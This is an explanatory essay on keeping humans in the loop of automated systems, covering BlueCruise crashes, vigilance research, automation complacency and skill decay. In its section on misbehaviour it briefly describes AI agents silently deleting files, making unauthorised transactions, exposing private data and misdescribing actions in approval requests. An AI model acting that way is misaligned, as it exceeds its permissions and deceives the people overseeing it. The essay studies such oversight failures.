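# Keeping a human in the loop of highly automated systems: monitoring, takeover warnings and accountability for misbehaviour

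## What does the human in the loop of an automated system do?

A human in the loop is a person on whom an automated system depends for part of its safe operation. Engineers, armed forces and regulators use the phrase for several different jobs. One is the job of a driver using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, who must watch the road the whole time and be ready to take control at once. Ford says the system accelerates, brakes and keeps the car centred in its lane, while a camera tracks the driver's head position and gaze to check for attention. BlueCruise works only on approved roads, which Ford calls Blue Zones. In Europe these cover more than 84,000 miles across 16 countries, according to a Ford figure reported by Autocar.

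On 24 February 2024, a Ford with BlueCruise on hit a stationary Honda on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Ford hit two stationary cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, also fatally. Neither Ford stopped for the vehicles ahead, and the drivers, who were responsible for catching such failures, did not do so in time. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, concluded that the drivers' overreliance on the system contributed to both crashes.

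Those drivers had the job of watching and intervening. A second job is approving each action. For example, an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks for its user, may stop and ask permission before it changes a file. A third is responding when a car that otherwise drives itself requests a takeover. The fourth is bearing responsibility afterwards, which can fall to someone who had no real chance to change the outcome. Legal responsibility is a separate question. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase "human in the loop" to three sources. In aviation the human prevents unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the human gives feedback that is used to train the model further.

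One person often holds several of these jobs at once, but each requires something different. Approving a proposed action requires understanding it, watching requires attention over hours, and answering a request requires switching quickly from another task. Bearing responsibility requires no ability, so an organisation can assign it without checking whether the person can do any of the other jobs.

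### Supervisory control and the loop

In what engineers call supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and intervenes when needed, while the system does the moment-to-moment work. The idea owes most to Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army study of air defence, traces it to his interest in space flight. Signals to a distant craft can take minutes or hours, which makes it impossible to steer from the ground, so Sheridan proposed putting some of the control on board and having people on the ground send instructions.

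Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, compare the supervisor to a manager with staff. The manager gives general directions, the staff turn them into detailed actions, and the staff report back in summary. They divide the work into five steps:

1. plan what the system should do;
2. instruct it;
3. monitor how it carries out the instructions, with small adjustments;
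4. intervene when the automatic control is not coping;
5. learn from the experience, so as to plan better.

The steps repeat at different rates. Monitoring and adjusting alternate quickly, intervention leads back to new instructions less often, and learning feeds into planning more slowly still. A later list from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society adds diagnosing problems as a separate step between monitoring and intervening. This matters because a person can notice that something is wrong and still not know what to do about it.

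A BlueCruise driver spends seconds on planning and instructing the system, monitors it for nearly all the rest of the journey, and rarely intervenes. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described such jobs as having "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

The vocabulary of loops describes whether the person is really supervising the system. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) wrote *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* for a working group of researchers and carmakers from Europe, North America and Japan, whose members disagreed about what "the loop" was. They settled on defining it by whether the driver physically controls the car and whether the driver monitors the situation. A driver who does both is in the loop, one who only monitors is on the loop, and one who does not monitor is out of the loop, even with both hands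 on the wheel. Merat and colleagues treat these as regions of a continuum, since a car can, for instance, steer while still passing some force back through the wheel.

In automated systems generally, a person in the loop acts or approves each action. A person on the loop watches and can intervene. A person out of the loop no longer follows what the system is doing well enough to intervene. By these definitions, many people described as "in the loop" are on the loop at best. Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce, shows how small the steps between levels are. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, at level 6 it gives the operator a limited time to veto, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the operator. An inattentive operator who does not respond therefore stops the system at level 5 but lets it proceed at level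 6.

To monitor well, a person has to maintain what Mica Endsley called situation awareness. Her 1995 definition, which Merat and colleagues adopt, has three parts: perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. A driver behind a stopped car has to see it, understand that it is stationary rather than slow, and foresee that her own car will hit it unless something changes. Looking at the road gives her the first part at most. Merat and colleagues likewise write that attending to the driving is insufficient without an understanding of how the situation will develop.

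### What the levels of driving automation ask of the driver

SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Levels 2 to 4 mark the changes in the human's duty that matter most for supervision. At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must "constantly supervise" (SAE, 2021). At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives itself under set conditions and the driver may look away, but must drive when the feature requests it. At Level 4, the feature makes no such request. *Levels of Automation*, a summary from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes the occupant's role as "you ride", though only within limited service areas.

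BlueCruise is a Level 2 system. Driving with hands off the wheel makes the car feel more automated than that, but the driver has the same duty to watch as with hands on.

The duties at Levels 2 and 3 fail in different ways. At Level 2 the driver must notice whatever the system misses. A system that has not detected an obstacle cannot warn of it, so the car may drive towards it without warning, and the safeguard fails if the driver misses it too. At Level 3 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, states explicitly that the driver has no obligation to monitor the road or the feature. The system must recognise its own limits and issue a takeover request, a signal that the person must take control. This can fail if the request comes late or never comes, or if the driver responds slowly or badly. Two intervals therefore matter at Level 3: the takeover time, from the request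 to the driver's first deliberate control input, and the time budget, from the request to the moment the system can no longer cope. An experiment in which drivers respond promptly to requests gives little reassurance about Level 2, where the system may never issue one.

Merat and colleagues note that a camera pointed at the driver can help keep the driver's attention on the road at Level 2, whereas at Level 3 it can only verify that the driver is present and receptive, for example awake and able to hear the alert.

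The SAE role table, reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's law firm guide *Level of Driving Automation*, requires the Level 3 driver to be receptive to certain failures in the vehicle's own systems as well as to requests to take over. Merat and colleagues write that Level 3 deliberately takes the driver out of the loop, but that given how real systems behave, the driver may have to stay on the loop to be receptive at all. If they are right, the driver is only partly free to look away. They also point out that one car may offer several modes and change between them during a trip, which changes the driver's duty whether or not the driver has noticed.

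### What counts as misbehaviour

A supervisor has to catch misbehaviour, meaning an action by an automated system that its operator neither intended nor permitted, whatever the cause. The word does not imply a motive or a fault in the machine.

Missing an obstacle is misbehaviour in this sense, because the car does something its driver did not intend. The Ford in San Antonio, for example, kept going towards a stopped car. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* explains that partial automation relies on the driver to detect hazards, so a car can misbehave while working as its maker designed it.

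A system that is in the wrong mode is also misbehaving. If a car switches from a mode in which the driver may look away to one in which she must watch, and she misses the change, the car is operating in a mode she did not permit. Merat and colleagues list unnoticed transitions of this kind among the consequences of automation, drawing on earlier reviews, mostly of aviation research.

AI agents can take a much wider range of actions. Mitchell and colleagues give examples such as silently deleting files, making unauthorised financial transactions and exposing private data. Approval complicates the definition of misbehaviour. A user who approves a deletion without reading the request has permitted it, at least formally, so the failure is one of supervision. If the request misdescribed the deletion, the user permitted something else, and the deletion is misbehaviour.

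### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper by a psychologist at University College London, gives the classic explanation of why a person whose only task is to watch for these things and step in would be bad at it. Its main examples are process plants, such as chemical works and power stations, but some come from the flight deck.

1. Designers regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers could not think how to automate, which may form no sensible whole.
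2. Two kinds of task remain: monitoring the automatic system, and taking over (or calling someone more experienced) when it fails.
3. Taking over requires manual skill, and manual skill decays without use. A practised operator moves a process to a new setting in a few smooth actions. One who has only been watching may make it swing around the target, and then cannot easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from his own clumsy corrections.
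4. Diagnosing the fault requires knowledge of the process. People retrieve knowledge well only if they use it often, and they acquire this kind by acting and seeing the results. Classroom teaching without practice mostly does not stick.
5. Decisions also depend on a current picture of what the process is doing, and this takes time to build. Operators under manual control would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get it. Someone who must act quickly after a spell of mere watching has to act on very little.
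6. Takeovers happen when something has gone wrong, so they call for unusual actions. The operator needs more skill than average at that moment and a lighter workload, and automation has supplied the reverse.
7. Monitoring fares no better. People cannot keep up effective visual attention to a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm must therefore do the watching, and someone then has to notice when the alarm fails.
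8. The company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, and yet it asks the operator to check the computer's decisions.

Bainbridge concludes that automation gives the operator a task that only someone in active control could perform. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

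Experiments can test several of these steps separately. They can measure whether and how fast skill fades without use, whether recall depends on use, and how long it takes to rebuild a picture of the situation. They can also test whether attention gives out after half an hour (the fall in detection over time is known as the vigilance decrement) and whether people check a system less the longer it has worked well. The answers may vary from field to field. Loss of skill should be less of a problem for a BlueCruise driver than for a control-room operator, because the driver still parks and drives through towns by hand. Lacking a current picture of the situation should be a bigger problem for the driver, who has seconds to respond where the operator might have minutes, although a stretch of motorway is also much quicker to take in than a chemical plant.

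The first step describes how designers behave, which they could change. Hawley and colleagues cite a proposal by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) that designers weigh the need for active human participation when they decide what to automate, even if the system then performs less well than full automation might in theory. The eighth step is closer to logic, because nobody can retrace in real time a calculation that is faster and takes in more than a person can. But Bainbridge allows that a person can still judge whether a decision is acceptable, and for some decisions that is enough. For example, a driver can see that the car is not braking without being able to compute a braking curve.

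Her own evidence was mixed on whether automation makes performance worse overall. She reports experiments by Ephrath and Young in which people did better under manual control when they had a single control loop to manage, but better with an autopilot in a busier cockpit simulator. Her argument predicts trouble when the automation fails, and a system can have a lot of such trouble even while its average performance improves. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, returned to her paper three decades later and used case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies persist. Evidence about drivers came more slowly. In 2018 Merat and colleagues wrote that more automation was still commonly suggested to compromise drivers' ability to intervene, but without concrete evidence.

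Bainbridge also drew a design rule from the time an operator needs to understand the state of the process. If the operator can safely take several minutes to work out what is happening, manual shutdown is usable. If a failure unfolds within seconds and without warning, the response must be automatic and reliable, and where engineers cannot achieve that and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. A stationary car on a motorway fits neither case well, because the driver has only seconds to respond but can see the car before the danger becomes acute, though only if they are watching the road.

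## Why does attention fade when a reliable system only has to be watched?

Bainbridge took her half-hour limit on watching a quiet display from research into a wartime problem. British aircrew hunting U-boats over the Bay of Biscay had to watch a radar screen for hours, looking for blips. They were well trained and had every reason to care, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter written with tank crews in mind, reports that the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

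Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, was a simple version of the monitoring job. Participants watched a six-inch pointer move round a blank white face, one step a second, and had to report when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. According to PsyToolkit, an online library of psychology experiments, these double jumps made up just over half a percent of all steps, or roughly one every three minutes. Over a two-hour watch, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

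Later experiments found this vigilance decrement with many other displays. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the loss in the first 15. A half-hour watch is therefore long enough for most of the decline to occur. The size of the loss varies. In three early experiments from different laboratories, detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two. People also take longer to notice changes as a session goes on, as a 1978 study for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, found when 26 men and 26 women watched a simulated radar display for two hours.

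*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review from Dalhousie University in Canada, reports that Mackworth reduced or removed the decrement with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but that urging participants to be especially attentive had no effect. The latter result is discouraging for Level 2 driving, where the main safeguard is an instruction to pay attention.

### Seeing less or reporting less

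Someone who fails to report a signal may not have perceived it, or may have perceived something and judged it too doubtful to report. Signal detection theory separates the two. As Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, explains, the theory assumes that signals usually produce a stronger impression than non-signals but that the two overlap, so the watcher needs a cut-off above which to say "yes". Two measures describe the watcher. They use the hit rate H, the share of signals reported, and the false alarm rate F, the share of non-signals reported:

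d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. The first measure, d′, is sensitivity, or how well the watcher tells signals from non-signals. The second, c, is the criterion, which is zero when the watcher has no bias toward or against reporting a signal and rises as the watcher becomes more reluctant to report.

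Suppose a watcher starts with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate. The table shows two ways her hit rate could then drop to about 70%.

| Invented example | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Later, if she has become reluctant to report | 70% | 1% | 2.85 | 0.90 |
| Later, if her attention is elsewhere a fifth of the time | 72% | 4% | 2.33 | 0.58 |

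The reluctant watcher can still tell signals from non-signals nearly as well as before, but she now wants stronger evidence before she reports one. Judged by total errors, she has improved, even though she misses three times as many signals. If 100 of 2,000 events are signals, she makes 105 errors at the starting rates (10 misses and 95 false alarms) and 49 at the later rates (30 misses and 19 false alarms).

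Whether that is a good trade depends on what the errors cost. Gawron gives the formula for the best cut-off:

β = [P(N) / P(S)] × [V(CR) + C(FA)] / [V(H) + C(M)]

P(N) and P(S) are the probabilities of a non-signal and a signal, V is the value of a correct rejection or a hit, and C is the penalty for a false alarm or a miss. The cut-off β is a likelihood ratio that sets how many times more likely the impression must be under a signal than under a non-signal before the watcher should say yes. When 5% of events are signals and all the stakes are equal, the best β is 19, so the reluctant watcher has moved closer to the optimum by going from about 1.7 to about 13. But if the stakes on a signal are a hundred times those on a non-signal, the best β is 0.19, and she should report even weak suspicions. Driving is much more like the second case, because braking unnecessarily usually does little harm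 and missing a stopped car can kill.

Psychologists have argued since 1963 about which of these changes explains the decrement. *The vigilance decrement* reports that Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a stricter criterion in that year, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found falling sensitivity. By 1977 John Swets, one of the theory's developers, considered a stricter criterion the consistent result and a fall in sensitivity less likely. But a 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of the 138 experimental conditions it covered.

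Some of that fall in sensitivity may come from how sensitivity is calculated. A watcher who starts with almost no false alarms cannot make many fewer, so growing reluctance to respond reduces only the hits, and the calculated sensitivity drops. Thomson, Besner and Smilek tested this in 2016 by asking people to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a stream of words. For one group they included other animals as lures, which raised the number of false alarms. When they compared responses to targets and lures alone, the criterion still shifted but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the earlier evidence.

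Inattention can also be mistaken for lower sensitivity and greater reluctance to report. In the last row of the table, the watcher is as sensitive and as willing to report as ever whenever she attends, but her lapses lower d′ and raise c. McCarley and Yamani (2021) used a method that estimates lapses separately and found that sensitivity fell while reluctance and lapses both increased. When other researchers applied the method to a larger data set, they found evidence for lapses rather than lost sensitivity. The growing reluctance is well established. Sensitivity probably does fall in some tasks, but nobody has settled which.

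Lapses probably matter most for a driver. An attentive driver can tell a stopped car in plain view from an empty lane so easily that the criterion hardly matters. Reluctance matters more when signals are ambiguous, and may also matter more for people reviewing an AI agent's commands. Their declining detection of dangerous commands is discussed later.

### Why the decline happens

In a 2008 review, Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued that watching is hard work because sustained attention uses up a limited supply of mental resources faster than it can refill. People who have just finished a vigilance task do tend to rate it as demanding and stressful, and harder tasks tend to produce steeper declines. Warm and two colleagues had earlier written that "under load is a myth", a remark Gawron quotes.

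The opposing view is that watchers have too little to do, become bored and grow less alert. Gawron cites evidence that falling arousal plays a role. Detection is poorer when physiological arousal is lower, and stimulants, loud noise and the threat of an electric shock improve performance. But newly trained operators' performance declines more over time than that of experienced operators, although the new operators seem more motivated and aroused.

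A more specific proposal is that the watcher's mind wanders. Their thoughts move to something else for a while and then return, so performance suffers from gaps in attention even though ability is intact. This fits both the recent evidence on lapses and Mackworth's telephone call, which the depletion account has trouble explaining because a telephone call gives little rest.

Watchers may also be learning how rare the signals are. Trainees usually see many signals in a short time, so they start the real task expecting too many and reporting too often. In 1978 Angus Craig reanalysed 30 published studies and found that participants at first gave more responses than there were signals, then moved towards one response per signal. Gawron adds that lowering the signal rate during training reduced the decrement in new operators. She also describes a "vicious circle" in which a watcher who reports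 less comes to believe that signals are rarer, and so becomes even more reluctant to report them.

These accounts lead to different remedies. If attention is depleted, the watcher needs rest or an easier task, and if she is bored, she needs more to do. If she has adjusted to rare signals, rest will not help much, but changing how often signals appear or the consequences of missing one might. One way to tell depletion from boredom is to make the task harder and see how the decline changes, but the results conflict. Speeding up the events the watcher must inspect generally makes the decline worse. But when Jack Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours, they found little or no decline, although the participants missed plenty of signals throughout.

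The Dalhousie review agrees with Broadbent that no single theory would explain all the findings. That seems right, and it means a remedy that works for one monitoring job may do nothing for another.

### Automation complacency

Mackworth's participants had no reason to trust the clock, but a person supervising an automated system has seen it work correctly, perhaps for months, so she has a reason to look elsewhere. Automation complacency means checking the system less than its actual reliability warrants.

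Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the classic experiment in 1993. Participants in a simplified flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while automation looked after the engine gauges, and they had to catch any fault the automation missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between higher and lower for others. Those with constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures. The problem went away when watching the gauges was the only task, which suggests that people had been shifting their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it more.

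In these sessions the automation failed repeatedly, and each failure that a participant noticed was a reminder to keep checking. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman made the automation fail only once, either early or late in the session, and fewer people caught the late failure. A single failure is closer to what someone faces when her system has never failed before, and the result shows that time has an effect even when people have no series of failures to learn from.

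A supervisor can miss a failure without being complacent. If she divides her attention sensibly between several jobs, she will sometimes be looking at the wrong one when a failure occurs. To judge complacency, an experimenter therefore needs a standard for how often she should have looked. The standard is strict for a partially automated car because the car may give no warning of a hazard, so looking away for long is unsafe even if the car fails very rarely.

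*Effect of NDRTs on Driver Behaviour Patterns During Silent Automation Failures*, a study of non-driving-related tasks such as using a phone, predicts that drivers will look away from the road more as cars become more automated, and suggests boredom, complacency and high trust as reasons. The safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had been looking at her phone.

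Complacency and the vigilance decrement are separate problems, though they can easily occur together. A complacent driver no longer checks enough, whereas the decrement also affects a driver who is trying to monitor properly. Catching drivers who use their phones would therefore address only part of the risk.

### Watching the road for 40 minutes

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) had participants sit in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes with only one job, to look out for roadside hazards. Participants detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and reacted more slowly to the ones they did detect. They also rated the monitoring as demanding and stressful, much as participants in traditional vigilance experiments do.

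A follow-up with 60 licensed drivers, mostly students, varied how hard the monitoring was. The car drove itself at 60 miles an hour along a straight, foggy road, passing a car stopped at a junction every two or four seconds. About one in 19 of the stopped cars stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane. Participants had to press a steering-wheel button for those and ignore the rest. Detection fell by between 6% and 20% over the drive, depending on the condition, and nearly all of the drop came between the first and second ten minutes. Participants also detected fewer hazards overall when cars appeared more often or unpredictably on either side of the road.

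The researchers concluded that overload caused the decline, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the decline itself. The depletion account predicts that detection will fall faster under harder conditions, but these conditions lowered detection throughout the drive without significantly speeding up its fall. False alarms fell along with hits, as they would if drivers were growing more reluctant to report danger. One car in ten had been dangerous during practice, so participants had good reason to lower their expectations. Measured sensitivity also fell, but the researchers used a measure called A′. Simulations by McCarley and colleagues, described in the Dalhousie review, show that A′ drops when people become more reluctant, even if their true sensitivity has not changed.

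Greenlee told the Texas radio station KTTZ that people usually detect 80% or 90% of hazards at first, and that the drop ranged from 10% to 40% across his studies. Neither experiment compared automated driving with manual driving, which also becomes tiring. According to Visual Expert, a consultant's website, 2022 work by the same three researchers showed larger effects in automated cars than in conventional ones.

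In Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), Greenlee says that drivers must stay alert until automation is completely reliable, and that his research "clearly shows that is not happening". The experiments support that claim for the task he set, but how far it applies to real roads depends on how much the task resembles driving.

### Do laboratory tasks exaggerate the problem?

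Peter Hancock argued in 2013 that typical laboratory displays cause much of the decline in vigilance, because they are dull and give people no control over what they do. Real watchkeepers can often take breaks, talk to a colleague or switch tasks, and Mackworth had already shown that a break or an interruption can restore performance. In 2014, James Szalma and colleagues found no decline when observers moved through a realistic three-dimensional scene. In another experiment, where participants watched for threats to a drone, the decline disappeared once they could destroy a threat after detecting it, which fits Hancock's point about control.

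Greenlee's drivers also moved through a three-dimensional scene, and their detection still fell, so that kind of realism does not by itself prevent the decrement. But his task was artificial in a more important way, because each stopped car in the follow-up was visible for only about a third of a second. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection declines for brief signals but not for ones that stay in view. The stationary Honda in San Antonio stayed in view, so a driver who glanced away and back could still have seen it. The simulator percentages should therefore not be read as the share of stopped cars that a BlueCruise driver would hit.

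Other features of the simulator made the job easier than real supervision. Dangerous cars appeared every 38 or 75 seconds on average, whereas a driver may use partial automation for weeks without meeting a serious failure, and people are worse at detecting rarer signals. The experimenters had also taken away the participants' phones. So a diligent driver probably loses the ability to spot an obvious hazard more slowly than the experiment suggests, but an ordinary driver probably looks away more often.

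A two-hour simulation of drone supervision comes closer to a working environment. At the University of Central Florida, 131 students each supervised four drones while handling messages, warning lights and other small jobs. In one surveillance task they counted green diamonds on a map, and in another they checked whether the automation had correctly marked enemy tanks, which looked much like friendly ones. The automation proposed an answer each time, and the student confirmed or changed it. It was right 86.7% of the time for one group and 60% for the other.

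Variety did not prevent a decline in performance, but it changed when the decline appeared. With the less reliable automation, accuracy on the tank task was fairly steady for 45 minutes, fell over the next hour, and recovered in the last 15 minutes. The dip was smaller with the more reliable automation, and the students' accuracy held up better on the diamonds. The late recovery may have come because the students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes. If so, motivation could make up for whatever resources they had used up. The students were not trained drone operators. Professional crews might do better, or they might be more bored after many missions than students are on their first.

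This is a fair reply to Hancock, since a decline occurred in a varied task with real decisions to make. It also supports part of his case, because the usual 20 to 35 minutes did not apply. Nobody can therefore set a safe length of watch for one job by using the figure from another.

Students with the more reliable system agreed with it much more often, as research on complacency would predict. But on the tank task, both groups unexpectedly accepted the automation's proposals less often as time went on and they grew tired, and by the end they were relying on it less than its accuracy justified. The researchers suggest that tired students stopped judging the automation's advice because doing so had become one more chore.

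## Why do attentive supervisors still respond late or wrongly?

A supervisor who is awake, rested and looking in the right place can still act too late or do the wrong thing. She may not know what the system is doing, or she may have lost the skill to take over. She may also see the danger but wait because she expects the system to deal with it.

People who have only been supervising a process handle its failures worse than people who have been controlling it, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, list four consequences of taking the operator out of direct control: failing vigilance, complacency, lost situation awareness and decayed manual skill. The last two could still impair someone who never stopped checking. Kaber and Endsley treat misplaced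 trust as part of complacency, but drivers on a Swedish test track trusted their car wrongly while watching the road, so expectation needs separate treatment.

### Losing the picture

Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated, and the crew did not notice. When the compensation stopped, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the pilots recovered it. A pilot flying by hand would have noticed the engine problem from having to push harder and harder against the controls.

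Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied the loss of situation awareness in a laboratory. Participants made navigation decisions under five arrangements: deciding alone, receiving advice from an expert system (a program that recommends choices), approving the system's choice before it took effect, having a chance to veto it, and leaving everything to the system. When the system later failed, participants had to decide for themselves. Those with poorer situation awareness took longer, and awareness depended heavily on how much control participants had kept.

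Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. A person who chooses a route has to compare the alternatives, and still knows something about them when the system fails. It is possible to follow every step of a program's choice without making that comparison. This resembles the generation effect in memory research, in which people remember material they produced themselves better than material they only read.

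Poor awareness and slow decisions occurred together in the experiment, but automation could have caused both, so poor awareness may not have caused the slow decisions. Skill decay is an unlikely explanation because one laboratory session is too short for people to lose a skill.

If passivity is the problem, it should matter which part of the job the computer takes. Kaber and Endsley tested ten ways of dividing a job between person and computer. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen, and there were always too many to catch, so the students needed a strategy. They handled the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out. They handled fewer when they worked entirely by hand or when the computer helped devise the strategy. A computer that only advises can therefore hinder people more than one that does the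 physical work.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments comparing different amounts of automation. They were testing whether more automation helps while it works but hurts more when it fails, which they call the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage or took over a later stage. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by amount of automation and separately by how well people did. They then used Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings, to measure how closely the rankings agreed. It is +1 if they match completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

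| Outcome | Experiments with data | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack idea predicts, but the evidence on failure is thinner than the evidence on routine work. Five of the nine experiments found worse recovery with more automation. One of the other four, by Endsley and Kaber themselves, found better awareness with more automation.

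Onnasch and her colleagues also looked separately at six experiments in which automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. The tau for recovery was −0.90, and they concluded that designers worried about breakdowns should leave people some part in choosing and carrying out actions. That advice is sensible and fits the idea about passive processing. But only two of the six experiments measured recovery, and both came from the same research group, so the −0.90 is weak evidence by itself.

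Tau also shows direction without size. An experiment with two conditions can only score +1, 0 or −1, however large or small the difference between them. A designer needs the size, because the right choice depends on how often the automation fails. Take an invented case in which extra automation cuts operator errors from 5 to 2 per thousand routine operations, but raises them from 100 to 300 per thousand operations in which the automation fails. If p is the share of operations in which it fails, the extra automation reduces total errors when

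0.2p < 0.003(1 − p)

which means when p is below about 1.5%. The experiments support the signs in such a calculation but cannot supply the numbers, and errors during failures may also cost far more than routine ones.

#### The nuclear control room

Most of the participants in those 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the results would carry over to real control rooms. According to their slides for *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), their doubt came from studies at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, which runs a simulated nuclear control room. In a related exchange, they argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so nobody can predict performance in a power station by scaling up a laboratory task.

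Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the lumberjack model directly in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, using a full-scope nuclear simulator and expert operators doing realistic work. The operators ran test procedures on a pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. At some point a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation handled the fault no worse and had better situation awareness, as the study measured it. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

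Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had made a valve in the plant fail, while the procedure system, whose degree of automation it varied, kept working. That system was designed to help people manage faults, so it might well have helped them manage this one. To test the lumberjack model, the procedure system itself would have had to disappear or recommend a wrong step.

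They had four further objections:

- The awareness measure asked operators which plant readings mattered most. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
- The operators' own ratings did follow the lumberjack pattern, with more out-of-the-loop problems at higher automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning had discounted these.
- With eight crews in each condition, the study may have been too small to detect a difference.
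- It did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether a gain there came with a loss elsewhere.

The objection about the valve seems right. The study is therefore evidence that experienced crews can use a great deal of working automation without becoming worse, or at least not dramatically worse, at handling a plant fault. This is useful because operators have to deal with stuck valves as well as faulty software. But the study doesn't show how crews respond when the automation itself fails. The pooled laboratory experiments can't settle that for experts either, and Wickens and colleagues themselves call the question open.

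Other encouraging results from realistic settings have a similar limitation. *Impact of Automation*, by Balfe and colleagues, studied a complex control environment and found the lowest workload and the most consistent performance at the highest level of automation. Workload fell even during disruptions. But operations can be disrupted while the automation works properly, so this result does not necessarily show how supervisors cope when the automation fails.

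For a Level 2 driver, the two kinds of failure occur together. A stopped car ahead is an event outside the system, like the stuck valve, but if the system does not brake for it, the automation has failed too. The lumberjack model therefore applies more directly to the BlueCruise crashes than the Halden result does.

### Which skills fade

Bainbridge expected operators to lose both the manual skill to control a process and the knowledge to diagnose it. Airline pilots are a good group for comparing the two losses because they fly with automation for much of their careers but must still be able to fly without it.

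Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and removed the automation in steps. With the autopilot off, the pilots steered by hand but still followed the flight director's instructions. With the flight director off as well, they had to work out where to steer from the instruments. In the most demanding condition, they also had to keep track of where they were and where they should be going. The researchers counted the tasks in which a pilot strayed significantly from the correct speed, altitude or course.

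*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015), an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, reports that pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft held up well, even among those who said they rarely practised. Their cognitive skills had weakened more. For instance, they had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to build a picture of where they are, rely on it and keep updating it, and called this "flat-out intellectual work".

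These uneven losses might mislead an airline, because a pilot who can still fly a smooth approach by hand looks competent, and may feel competent, even when unable to work out what has gone wrong. The crew of Air France 447 needed that diagnostic skill when their airspeed readings became unreliable in 2009. Casner's team suggested that pilots may keep their cognitive skills if they stay actively engaged in the flight while the automation works, which would link skill decay to the passive processing that Endsley and Kiris described. If so, some hand-flying practice on each trip would not be enough.

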